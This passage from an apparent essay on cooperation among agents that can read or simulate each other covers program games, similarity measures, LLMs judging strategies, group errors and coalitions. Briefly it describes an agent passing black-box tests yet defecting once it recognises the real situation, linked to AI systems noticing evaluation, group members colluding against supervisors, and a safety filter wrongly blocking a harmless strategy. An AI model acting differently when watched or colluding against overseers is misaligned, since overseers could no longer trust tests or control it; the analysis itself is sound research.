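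| DupocBot | If it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it |
| CupodBot | Unless it can prove that the other program will defect against it |

When the programs can read each other in full, the game has equilibria in which both players always cooperate, equilibria in which both always defect, and one in which they both cooperate 11 times out of 18. To find out which would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated 1,000 populations, each starting from a random mixture of programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. All the populations ended up fully cooperative. DupocBot survived in every one, usually alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

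In the partially transparent version, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs instead of its opponent's code. The more a program resembles the real opponent, the higher its probability. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance either by the number of opponents against which two programs act differently or by the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's.

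The transparency level is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes on average. At 0, the information reveals nothing about which program the opponent is, and at 1 it identifies the program exactly. At 0.5, the remaining uncertainty is about the same as with three equally likely programs.

A program then adds up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level. DupocBot, for example, cooperates with CooperateBot, TitForTatBot and copies of itself. With no information about its opponent, it assigns these three a total probability of 0.375, so it defects at a caution level of 0.5. If it instead assigns 0.6 to a copy of itself, 0.15 each to TitForTatBot and OBot, and 0.1 to CupodBot, the total for opponents it would cooperate with is 0.75, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.7 but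 not at 0.8.

The next table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation was an equilibrium. It remained one at every higher level they tested.

| Caution level | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With a caution level of 0.8 and information about behaviour, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation was also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency, where they cycled and both players cooperated about a fifth of the time.

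Programs that act on the balance of probabilities therefore need surprisingly little information. At a caution level of 0.5, they can cooperate while still as uncertain as if they had ruled out only one or two of eight possible programs and the rest were equally likely.

However, the exact thresholds depend heavily on the set-up. The information never completely rules out any of the eight programs, so programs that require certainty need full transparency. Whenever a program learns anything, the real opponent has the highest probability. A program that relied on its best guess would therefore always be right, so the experiment tests incomplete models but not mistaken ones.

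Two of the pairings also depend on how long it takes to prove that a search for a proof has failed, which is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that such proofs are too long for the programs to find. If the programs can find them, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency. But for cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also exist in some ranges of low transparency and not in between, so more transparency can end cooperation. They leave open whether more transparency allows more cooperation in general.

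### Programs that look alike and act differently

The subject of the information can matter more than the amount. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about faked code also applies here. Transparency changes nothing if neither player randomises between programs and both can always swap their program for a lookalike that takes a different action. Duclaux and colleagues call the ability to make such swaps having undetectable deviations.

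To prove this, suppose that both farmers' programs dig in equilibrium. If A replaces its program with a lookalike that stays at home, B's program receives the same information as before and still digs, so A gets 0.75 instead of 0.5. It is therefore not an equilibrium for both to dig. The same argument rules out any outcome in which a player could gain by changing only its own action.

Agents can know a lot about each other and still be unable to cooperate. For example, suppose there are eight programs in four pairs, and the two programs in each pair look the same but always take opposite actions. A farmer who can see which pair the neighbour's program belongs to has narrowed eight possibilities down to two, for a transparency level of 0.67. That would have been enough for full cooperation at most caution levels in the experiment, but here neither farmer digs in equilibrium, because they still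 can't tell whether the other will dig. A level of 0.33 would be enough if each farmer could see whether the other's program was a conditional cooperator.

The theorem also limits what people can learn from black-box tests, in which testers see an agent's answers but not how it arrives at them. Such tests reveal only how the agent behaves in the cases tested, and as Duclaux and colleagues point out, it can act differently in every other case without anyone noticing. Tests can deter defection only if the agent can't tell them from the real situation.

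Suppose the neighbours run a farmer's program on a thousand invented seasons, and it digs in all of them. If the program can recognise the real season, for instance because the weather data match this morning's forecast, it can still stay at home then, and testing it on more invented seasons wouldn't reveal this. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with a current worry that AI systems may notice when people are evaluating them. Simulations of other agents have the same weakness if the copies can tell that they are copies.

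### Knowing only how alike two agents are

Two firms may know little about each other's agents except that both came from the same developer. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study games in which each agent, before it acts, sees a single number measuring how different the two agents are.

In their simplest example, each player chooses a threshold, and its program cooperates if the number it receives is no higher than that threshold. The number is the gap between the two players' thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both farmers choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the number never exceeds 1, so both always dig.

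Now suppose A lowers its threshold by x, where x is at most a half. The gap rises to x, so B's program stays at home with probability x. A's program compares the same gap with a lower threshold, so it stays at home with probability 2x. This saves A 0.25 × 2x = 0.5x, but A loses 0.75x because B digs less. A therefore does better to keep its threshold at 1. An agent that becomes more selfish also becomes less similar to the other agent, which can react to the drop in similarity without knowing what has changed.

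The distribution of errors matters too. If errors lie between 0 and 1, both farmers can dig every time. But suppose errors follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, and cooperating gives the other player exactly twice what the cooperator gives up. Then neither player cooperates more than half the time in any equilibrium.

The main theorem is that in any two-player game, every outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure needs only two values. In the proof, which resembles CliqueBot, the measure is 0 if both players submitted the programs specified for them and 1 otherwise, and a program that receives a 1 holds the other player to its minimax payoff. So a single number can support every outcome that full transparency can, but only if somebody picks the right measure and the players trust whoever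 computes it.

Unlike full transparency, more natural measures of similarity rule out unfair outcomes. Tennenholtz's theorem allows an equilibrium in which seven farmers dig and three rest. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that in two-player games like the ditch, both players earn the same in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. They assume that the measure treats both players alike, that no program looks more similar to an agent than that agent's own copy, and that an agent can always make itself look very different, whatever it does. A player who earned less than the other could then do better by submitting a copy of the other's program.

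These results are for pairs, and a rough extension to the public goods game suggests that noisy comparisons work less well in groups. Suppose each member sees the largest gap between its own threshold and anyone else's, plus its own random error. A member who lowers its threshold by x then withholds its contribution with probability 2x, and each of the others does so with probability x. The change doesn't pay if

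2(1 − r/n) ≤ r(n − 1)/n, which means r ≥ 2n/(n + 1).

The limit is 4/3 for a pair and approaches 2 as the group grows. When r is 1.5, full cooperation is stable only in groups of up to three. A measure more sensitive to a drop in an agent's contribution could support larger groups.

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complicated prisoner's dilemma in which two full cooperators get −1 each and two full defectors get −5 each. They trained the two networks in turns, each to do better against the current version of the other. In all 26 runs that started from random networks, the networks ended up close to mutual defection. Reacting to similarity helps an agent only if the other agent does so too, and a random network doesn't.

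In another 28 runs, Oesterheld and colleagues first trained each network to do well against a copy of itself and against random networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage but soon unlearned some of that cooperation. Partial cooperation survived in 26 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77, a little more than halfway from full defection to full cooperation. As with Boyd and Richerson's reciprocators, starting cooperation was harder than keeping some of it going, and the networks needed help to start.

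### Language models as readers of strategies

An agent that can see another's code still has to understand it. In 2013 members of the online forum LessWrong held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in which every program could read its opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that attempts to analyse the code failed so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored it and played at random. A second tournament, in 2014, gave programs a built-in way to simulate each other instead.

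Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In a second version, they removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names to make sure that the models weren't just recognising famous ones such as tit for tat. In a third, they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

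The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the twelve models, all of which reasoned step by step.

| Model | Original code | Strategy names disguised | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

The models evidently followed the logic of the code, since they did nearly as well without the names. Reasoning step by step helped a lot. Without it, Mistral Small got only 40.2% of the original programs right. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

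Even the best of these models were wrong about roughly one program in eight. Their task was also easier than the one the farmers face, since a strategy that always cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may still defect against the agent reading it. The models made more mistakes with programs that use random numbers, which also caused trouble for Alice when she simulated Bob's robot.

Agents that can read their opponents' code may also come to use it less. In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Over ten rounds, each agent could revise its program after seeing its opponent's previous one. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round. Afterwards they examined it much less and relied more on the record of play.

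Glass tested strategies written as short texts in plain language. In his game, one player, the dictator, has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other player or keeps them all. The dictator's decision may depend on the other player's text. The strategy "Mirror", for example, shares with anyone who would share with it. A language model reads both texts and determines what the dictator's strategy requires.

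Glass entered nine strategies, which gives 81 pairings of a dictator with a recipient, including each strategy paired with itself. Claude Opus 4.6 judged all of them first. GPT-5.6 Sol reached the same decision as Opus in 79 pairings (97.5%) and Claude Fable 5 in 78 (96.3%). There is no answer key, so these figures measure only how often the models agree, and all three could misread the same text in the same way.

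The models disagreed about five pairings, all borderline cases. One strategy shares with anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient in some non-trivial way, and the models differed on whether that counts as reciprocity. Fable 5's safety filters blocked eight other pairings because they misclassified a harmless strategy called "Chivalry" as a cybersecurity threat, so another model judged them.

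Sometimes a text has no single correct reading. When two copies of Mirror meet, each shares if the other would, so the texts are consistent with both sharing and with both refusing. FairBot has the same circularity, which Löb's theorem resolves. The language model resolved it by convention, on the grounds that strategies in the tradition of tit for tat are meant to cooperate. Glass agrees with this reading but notes that it comes from the model's disposition, not from the strategy. A group whose members used models with different dispositions could therefore fail to cooperate without any misreading.

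In this game, an agent loses much more when others misread it than when it misreads them. Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. Under his formula, a dictator who shares by mistake loses 0.68, while a recipient who gets nothing because the dictator misread it loses 3.43, about five times as much. An agent therefore has good reason to make its cooperation easy to recognise.

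### What errors do to a group

All these experiments put agents in pairs. The calculations below suggest how similar errors could affect a public goods game with r = 1.5, where each member has to judge all the others.

Errors of judgement compound like the accidental lapses in the first section. If each judgement is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a member of a group of ten judges all nine others correctly with probability 0.99⁹, or 0.91. In a group of a hundred, the probability falls to 0.37.

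| Accuracy of each judgement | Group of 10 | Group of 100 | Group of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 99% | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 99.9% | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

To keep the same chance of judging everyone correctly, a group ten times as large needs about a tenth of the error rate.

In a group of 100 conditional cooperators, each member contributes only if it judges all the others to be cooperators. If each judgement is 99% accurate, about 37 members contribute. They lose 0.44 each and the rest gain 0.55 each, so the average gain is 0.18, compared with 0.5 if everyone contributed. Cooperation may fail completely even without free-riders, because a member that allows for the others' mistakes will predict that most of them won't contribute, and then it shouldn't contribute either.

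These failures come from false alarms, in which a member mistakes a cooperator for a free-rider. Missing a real free-rider does much less damage. In a group of a hundred with no false alarms, free-riding has no advantage as long as each of the other members misses a free-rider less than about 34% of the time. This is similar to the result for random inspections, where checking two thirds of the members was enough.

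So the accuracy that a large group needs depends on the kind of mistake. Its members can miss a free-rider a third of the time, but for a 90% chance of no false alarms in a group of a hundred, they can mistake no more than one cooperator in a thousand for a free-rider. Agents can often reduce false alarms, while missing more free-riders, by giving others the benefit of the doubt, much as Duclaux and colleagues' programs did at a lower caution level. Under a strict rule, large groups have more reason to do this than small ones.

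They can also repeat each judgement. If a member takes the majority verdict of three independent readings, each 99% accurate, the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.03%. Tripling the work this way raises the chance of judging all 99 others correctly from 0.37 to 0.97. But the readings may not be independent. Glass's three models disagreed only on borderline texts, which suggests that some texts are harder for every model, and a vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the readings share.

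Members who share a model also tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose all hundred members use the same model, so that they all read a given member correctly or all misread it. Each member's chance of getting everyone else right is still 0.37, but all of them now contribute about 37% of the time, whereas with 9,900 independent judgements this would practically never happen. If the members also run identical code, one judgement covers everybody, and it is right 99% of the time in a group of any size.

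The danger of a shared model is that every member can fail to recognise the same free-rider. If members make independent errors and each misses a free-rider 1% of the time, the free-rider fools about one of the other 99. If they all have the same blind spot, a free-rider who falls within it fools all 99 and collects 1.485. This may rarely happen by accident, but an agent that knew about the blind spot could exploit it on purpose.

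A group can also adopt a rule that tolerates some errors. Suppose each member contributes if it judges at least 95 of the other 99 to be cooperators. If judgments are 99% accurate and errors are independent, members of an honest group contribute 99.7% of the time, compared with 37% under the strict rule. The average payoff rises from 0.18 to almost 0.5.

Tolerance works even better in larger groups, because the share of mistaken judgements varies less. In a group of a thousand, a member makes about ten mistakes on average and very rarely more than twenty. A rule that allows up to twenty apparent free-riders, or 2% of the group, therefore keeps honest members contributing more than 99% of the time. With a rule like this, judgements no longer have to become more accurate as the group grows.

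The tolerance has to match how the errors are distributed, though. A margin of four is enough for scattered mistakes, but not if sixty of the hundred members run the same program and everyone else misreads it. The margin also means that members will overlook up to four real free-riders.

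## Who joins the group, and on what terms

An agent that correctly predicts what the others will do can openly refuse to contribute anyway. If the others still gain by going ahead, it benefits from their work without doing any. In most of the groups described so far, one known free-rider stopped all contributions, so an agent gained nothing by free-riding. But the members chose that strict rule themselves, and once somebody has refused, the others may do better by dropping it.

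### Staying away from the meeting

Economists know this objection from a debate about the Coase theorem. According to the theorem, people who can bargain and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome, meaning that nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Dixit and Olson, in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (1997), replied that a voluntary agreement has two stages. Each person first decides alone whether to take part. Those who take part then bargain, but even if the bargaining goes perfectly, it doesn't bind the people who stayed away.

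*The Possibility of Efficient Provision of a Public Good* (Shinohara, 2007) gives an example with three agents. A project costs 1 and is worth 0.75 to each of them, whether or not they pay. Participants share the cost, and they go ahead only if the project is worth more to them in total than it costs.

| Participants | Payoff of each participant | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
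| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.42 | none outside |

If all three take part, any of them could get 0.75 instead of 0.42 by staying away. If two take part, neither can leave without stopping the project. So in equilibrium, either two agents take part and the third free-rides, or nobody takes part.

The three agents are identical, so nothing determines which of them gets to stay away. If they can't arrange it, each may take part with some probability. Let C be the cost of the project, v its value to each agent, and M the smallest number of participants who would go ahead. Taking part and staying away are then equally good when

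P(exactly M take part, given that at least M do) = C/(Mv).

For the three agents, the right side is two thirds, so each takes part 60% of the time and the project goes ahead 65% of the time. In the next table, the project grows with the group so that it always costs a third of a unit per agent. If everyone took part, each would gain 0.42 whatever the group's size.

| Group size | Participants needed | Chance that each agent takes part | Chance that the project goes ahead |
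|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 60% | 65% |
| 6 | 3 | 14% | 3.6% |
| 12 | 6 | 12% | 0.13% |
| 30 | 14 | 4% | less than one in 100 billion |

The decline is much slower if the project stays the same size. With a cost of 1 and two participants needed, the project goes ahead 36% of the time in a group of ten and 31% in a group of a hundred.

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, studied a related game in which contributors don't get their money back if too few others contribute. They kept the required number of contributors fixed at some number above one and considered only equilibria in which all agents follow the same rule. They proved that in the best of these equilibria, both the chance of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows. If the project needs six contributors and contributing costs a fifth of what the project is worth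 to each member, nobody contributes in groups of more than 22. If contributing costs little enough, the chance of success levels off above zero as the group grows.

Hong and Lim (2016), in *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining*, had volunteers play Dixit and Olson's game in a laboratory. The groups fell short of full efficiency, but by less than the theory predicts, particularly when they had more members. Letting the players talk beforehand helped little. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024), in *Organizing for Collective Action*, study groups that can organise themselves even though each member's cost of taking part is known only to that member. They find that organised groups do substantially better than unorganised ones when the unorganised groups have little chance of success.

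The loss in the table arises because agents don't know who will take part. Agents that can predict one another should avoid most of this loss by settling on one set of participants and relying on it, but the agents outside that set still contribute nothing.

### Ten agents and a stable group of four

Suppose ten agents predict each other perfectly. Each can contribute 1 unit, which returns 0.3 units to each of the ten, including the contributor. The agents first decide whether to join the group, and the members then contribute if they gain by doing so together. With k contributors, each contributor earns 0.3k − 1 and each outsider earns 0.3k.

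| Contributors | Payoff of each contributor | Payoff of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2 | none outside |

When four agents contribute, each earns 0.2, while an outsider earns 1.2. An outsider would earn only 0.5 by joining, so it stays out. None of the four leaves, because the remaining three would lose by continuing and so would stop. The stable group has four members, although all ten agents would earn 2 each if everyone contributed.

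The number of agents doesn't affect the size of the stable group, as long as each contribution returns 0.3 to everyone. With a hundred agents, each would get 29 if all of them contributed, but the stable group would still have four members.

In the public goods game with r = 1.5, a contribution returns less to each agent as the number of agents grows, so the stable group has to be larger. It includes seven of ten agents, or 67 of a hundred, but each of those 67 gains only 0.005. A large group does cooperate in this case, but nearly all the benefit goes to the agents outside it.

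Small gains also make a group fragile. Dixit and Olson found that the efficient equilibrium in their model doesn't survive even very small transaction costs. Suppose that joining costs 0.25 in the ten-agent example, perhaps because members have to inspect each other before they bargain. Each member of a group of four would then end up with −0.05, so four agents won't join. Each member of a group of five would end up with 0.25, but any of them could earn 1.2 by staying away, since the other four would already have paid the joining cost and would still gain by contributing. Staying away is also better for each member of any larger group, so nobody joins. In the case with 67 members, any joining cost above 0.005 is enough to prevent a group from forming.

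Making it easier to model others can therefore keep the stable group from falling apart, but it doesn't bring in anyone else.

### Countries and islanders

Nobody can force a country to join a treaty on a shared resource such as the climate or an ocean. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to study agreements that last without an outside enforcer. The first solves jointly for the number of signatories, the terms and the behaviour of non-signatories. The second is an infinitely repeated game in which countries can renegotiate, so a punishment deters cheating only if the countries would not agree to call it off. In both models, agreements achieve little when many countries share the resource.

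This pessimism may depend too much on the examples economists chose. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* reports that the usual conclusion, that stable groups are small unless cooperation brings little benefit, is not robust when the analysis doesn't assume specific formulas for costs and benefits.

Experimental results also conflict with part of the theory. Players in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* formed larger coalitions when the public good was worth more, whereas in the ten-agent example, raising the return on a contribution from 0.3 to 0.6 would shrink the stable group from four to two.

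Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found more support for the theory, as few players joined a coalition that required members to take full account of the benefits to one another. When all players had to negotiate and the smallest minimum contribution anyone proposed was binding on everyone, they often came close to the best possible outcome. This fits Dixit and Olson's view that the problem is people's freedom to stay out rather than the bargaining.

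Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, show that the problem may remain even if members can shut outsiders out, because members can profit by letting them in later. In their example, two families on an island want an electricity cable. A good cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a poor one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they buy the good cable together, each gains 8.

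Now suppose family A refuses to join. Family B can buy a cable alone and sell A access afterwards, and they split A's benefit equally. B then gains 4 from the good cable and 5 from the poor one, so it buys the poor one. A gains 10, more than the 8 it would have got by joining. B could avoid this by committing in advance to buy nothing unless A pays its share. If A believed B would keep to this, it would expect to get 0 by refusing.

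Governments can also make staying outside less attractive. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance, for instance by restricting trade. He warns that restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

### Making every member decisive

In a program game, each of the ten agents can submit a program that contributes only if all ten programs do, a condition family B could not be sure of setting. If all ten do this, an agent that switches to refusing gets 0 instead of 2, so full cooperation is an equilibrium, as it is with CliqueBot. Full cooperation is also an equilibrium in Nöldeke and Peña's game when the project needs a contribution from every member.

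But if one agent refuses, the other nine would earn 1.7 each by going on without it and nothing by stopping. If their owners can rewrite the programs at this point, they will remove the condition that makes them stop. An agent that foresees this does better by refusing, since it then gets 2.7 instead of 2. Further agents can reason in the same way until only four contributors are left. Those four don't have to promise to stop if one of them leaves, because stopping would then be in their interest. A group of ten therefore needs programs that will stop after a refusal even when they would earn more by continuing.

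The programs don't have to be unalterable, though, and even a large group doesn't need near-certainty that they will stay unchanged. Let q be the probability that the programs stay unchanged after one agent refuses, and suppose that otherwise the remaining nine cooperate without it. Refusing then brings 2.7(1 − q) on average, so an agent gains nothing by refusing if q is at least 0.26. In a group of a hundred with the same return of 0.3, q needs to be only 0.024 or more, because each agent loses much more if the others stop cooperating. When r is fixed at 1.5, q has to be at least 0.63 for ten agents, and this threshold approaches two thirds as the group grows.

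The order in which agents commit also matters. If one agent can publish an irreversible refusal before the others write their programs, the other nine have no reason to wait for it. They will write programs that contribute if all nine do, and the agent that refused gets 2.7. This advantage depends on the others learning of the refusal in time, so agents that are easy to read can use that to stay outside the group.

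Economists disagree about which order of moves counts as voluntary. Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that Dixit and Olson's definition assumes that people can commit to ignoring offers for as long as they like, and that those who do so give up the chance to make an early offer of their own. They consider the first assumption uncontroversial and the second debatable. In program games, by contrast, everybody commits at the same time, and each program includes a response to those who refuse.

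### Promises that refer to other promises

People make conditional commitments too, as when a shop promises to match a competitor's price. Such promises can become circular. If two shops each promise to charge less than the other, no pair of prices satisfies both.

Kalai and colleagues avoided this in *A commitment folk theorem* (2010) by having each player choose from a fixed set of commitment devices. A device specifies what its owner will do against each device the other player might choose, so every pair of devices leads to a definite outcome. As Critch and colleagues explain, the devices don't randomise, but players may choose between them at random. For any two-player game, Kalai and colleagues constructed a set of devices that can sustain every feasible outcome in which each player gets at least what they can secure for themselves.

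Players in this model may also decline to commit and play the original game. Declining gives a player less of an advantage than staying away does in Dixit and Olson's model, because the other player's device can specify a response to somebody who hasn't committed. Joining is voluntary in both models, but only in this one can others bind themselves beforehand to treat an outsider badly.

*Definable and Contractible Contracts* (Peters and Szentes, 2012) extended the idea to contracts among any number of players. Each contract has a code number, as logicians number statements, and other contracts can depend on that number. This leads to another folk theorem when all players know each other's payoffs, but when players have private information, such contracts can achieve less than a central designer who sets the rules for everyone.

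Private information also makes the rule that all ten agents must contribute harder to use in practice, because the others may not know when an agent is unable to contribute. As with accidental lapses, the larger the group, the more often at least one member will fail to contribute.

The agents could lower the requirement to nine contributors out of ten. But if all ten are able to contribute, one of them can safely stay out and earn 2.7, and each would like to be that one. The tolerant rules in the last section also leave room for some agents to free-ride, and agents that predict each other well will know whether there is still room for another.

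Treaties often set such a threshold. Shinohara mentions the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which could not come into force without Russia. The European Union negotiated with Russia to persuade it to ratify. A member whose agreement is necessary can ask for something in return, so a rule that makes every member's agreement necessary gives them all a reason to bargain over the terms.

### Many possible agreements

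The folk theorem for program games allows many sets of terms. In the ten-agent example, any group of four or more could be the contributors, which gives 848 possible groups even if nobody can contribute part of a unit or take turns.

Agents that want different agreements may fail to reach any. Suppose agent 1 submits a program that accepts only plans in which agent 1 rests and the other nine agents contribute, and agent 2 submits a program that accepts only plans in which agent 2 rests. No plan satisfies both programs. If the other eight programs contribute only under a plan that everyone accepts, all ten agents get 0, even though each has read the others' code correctly.

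The methods that make programs robust to differences in wording don't remove this conflict. Oesterheld showed in a 2022 note that grounded programs and proof-based FairBots can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but both programs are designed to reach the same outcome. The programs designed by Cooper and colleagues can also cooperate despite differences in their code, but each still needs a rule for which actions to punish.

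For example, suppose agents 1 to 5 use such programs and expect all ten to contribute, while agents 6 to 10 expect only the first seven to. In the first simulated step, agents 8, 9 and 10 rest. Agents 1 to 5 treat this as defection and stop contributing in the next step. Agents 6 and 7 then see others break the agreement they expected, so they stop as well. Each program has predicted the others accurately and punished them for following a different plan.

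When the agents are identical, equal treatment is an obvious way to choose a plan, and the natural plan is for all ten to contribute. Equal treatment helps less when agents give up or gain different amounts by cooperating, because they can then disagree about what counts as equal. Simulated evolution succeeded in Duclaux and colleagues' experiment, but the two players there had only one obvious way to cooperate, so the result does not show how agents would choose among several.

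### Agreeing on what to do if they disagree

Agents that can't agree on the best terms may still agree to avoid the worst outcomes. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe* Pareto improvements for people who delegate their decisions. In a safe Pareto improvement, these people change their delegates' instructions so that everyone does at least as well as under the original ones, no matter how the delegates would have played.

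DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) adapted this to program games in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. For example, two farmers might want a sluice gate for their ditch and have to agree on a site.

| Site | Farmer A's gain | Farmer B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Near A's field | 3 | 1 |
| Near B's field | 1 | 3 |
| Halfway | 1 | 1 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

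If each farmer's program accepts only the site near its owner's field, the farmers build nothing. They can avoid this by each adding a clause to their program: "If our usual choices clash, and your program has this clause too, we build halfway." Both farmers then get 1 instead of 0 when their programs clash, and the clause has no effect otherwise.

So whatever B usually chooses, A seems to have no reason to leave the clause out, unless B has submitted a program that gives way to A only if A's program lacks the clause. In that case, adding the clause would reduce A's gain from 3 to 1. The result of DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore requires, roughly, that players not expect other programs to treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate.

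Under such conditions, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player prefers to be willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where it receives the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. For each farmer this payoff is 1, which it gets if the gate goes near the other's field. The guarantee holds even if they never agree on which equilibrium to play.

They also prove that no higher payoff is guaranteed. The farmers could toss a coin between the two better sites, which would give each of them 2 on average. But they might also disagree about the coin, with A and B each insisting on one weighted towards their own site.

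The clause also makes it safer for each farmer to insist on the nearer site. Without it, there is an equilibrium in which each farmer insists three quarters of the time and otherwise names the other site, and both earn 0.75 on average. With the clause, insisting never earns a farmer less than giving way, so both may insist every time. Each then earns 1, which is more than 0.75 but only half of what they would average by agreeing on either good site.

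For the ten agents, a guarantee of this kind could be worth more. Outcomes with six or fewer contributors aren't efficient, because everybody would prefer all ten to contribute. If seven contribute, each of the three outsiders earns 2.1, which is more than the 2 everyone would get if all ten contributed. The lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is therefore 1.1, which each contributor gets when seven contribute. If the guarantee carries over to groups of this size, agents whose programs clash could each count on 1.1 instead of 0.

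The ten agents would still need programs that the others can read and nobody can rewrite, with compatible clauses. One agent might also leave the clause out. If the other nine then abandon the project, a single program has again stopped all ten. If their clause lets them continue without that agent, it gives the agent a reason to leave the clause out.

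## How easy modelling can harm cooperation or turn it against outsiders

The ten agents in the last section could cooperate only if they could read one another's programs. But an agent that others can read is also easier to exploit. And group members who can rely on one another can also work together against customers, rivals or the people who supervise them.

### When one player can see the other's move

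Alice and Bob both gained when Alice could simulate Bob's robot before lending it money. Kovařík and colleagues (2023) also describe games in which simulation does harm.

In one guessing game, player B picks a number, player A tries to guess it, and the loser pays the winner 1. If there are ten numbers and A can only guess, A loses 0.8 a round on average. If A can pay 0.1 to simulate B, A wins every round and earns 0.9, while B loses 1. Kovařík and colleagues prove that whenever one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation never hurts the player who simulates or helps the player being simulated.

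In another game, simulation leaves both players worse off. A invites B to join a start-up that will earn each of them 100. B will keep the money in an account with a four-letter password. A could try to guess the password and steal the money. A correct guess would raise A's payoff to 200 and leave B with −10, but a wrong one would send A to prison, for a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, A won't try, so B can safely join. But if A can easily simulate B, A can learn the password. B expects the theft and turns down the invitation, so neither earns the 100.

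Simulation can even hurt the player who does it. In the next game, A can simulate B, and the table gives A's payoff first.

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| A plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

B gets 1 more by playing left than by playing right, whatever A does. Without simulation, B therefore plays left, A plays down, and A gets 2. But if B expects A to simulate, B can play right, because A will see this and play up. B then gets 2 instead of 1, and A gets only 1. If simulating reduces A's payoff by a small amount c, A simulates half the time in this equilibrium and earns 1 − c/2 on average. The equilibrium in which A gets 2 also remains, unless somebody pays A to simulate. A would therefore like to prove to B that it can't simulate.

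Players who would lose by being simulated can often prevent it, because the simulator needs their code. B can withhold it in the guessing game, and can leave the password out of it in the start-up game. Refusing is less useful to an agent that runs on a publicly available model, since others can predict much of its behaviour without its owner's permission. Refusal also doesn't help A in the last game, where B is happy to be simulated.

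A designer who wants to predict whether simulation will help could use the rule of thumb that it helps when the simulated player is the one who might betray the other, as in the lending example, and harms when the potential betrayer is the one simulating, as in the start-up example. But this rule doesn't cover the game in the table, where nobody betrays anyone. A simple test that works for every game is unlikely to exist, because Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether simulation adds an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game. This means roughly that the problem is at least as hard as proving that a large logic puzzle has no solution, which no known method can do quickly in every case.

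The hard cases in this result depend on exact ties between payoffs. If there are no such ties and simulation is easy enough, a computer can find all the equilibria in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. Kovařík and colleagues therefore recommend checking each setting before introducing simulation. But they study only two players. A full payoff table for a hundred farmers who each choose between two actions would have more than 10³⁰ entries, so a designer could check a group of that size only if its payoffs followed a simple formula.

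Making simulation as easy as possible isn't always the right aim. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game that is unfair to A if A never simulates B, and unfair to B if A always does. Either player can walk away, so both can gain only if simulation takes some effort, but not so much that A never uses it.

### Racing to commit

In the game in the table, simulation gave B the advantage of moving first. The same happens in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Each driver has an equilibrium that favours them, in which the other swerves. If somebody pays one driver to simulate the other, the equilibrium that favours the simulating driver disappears, because the other driver can go straight, knowing that the simulating driver will predict this and swerve.

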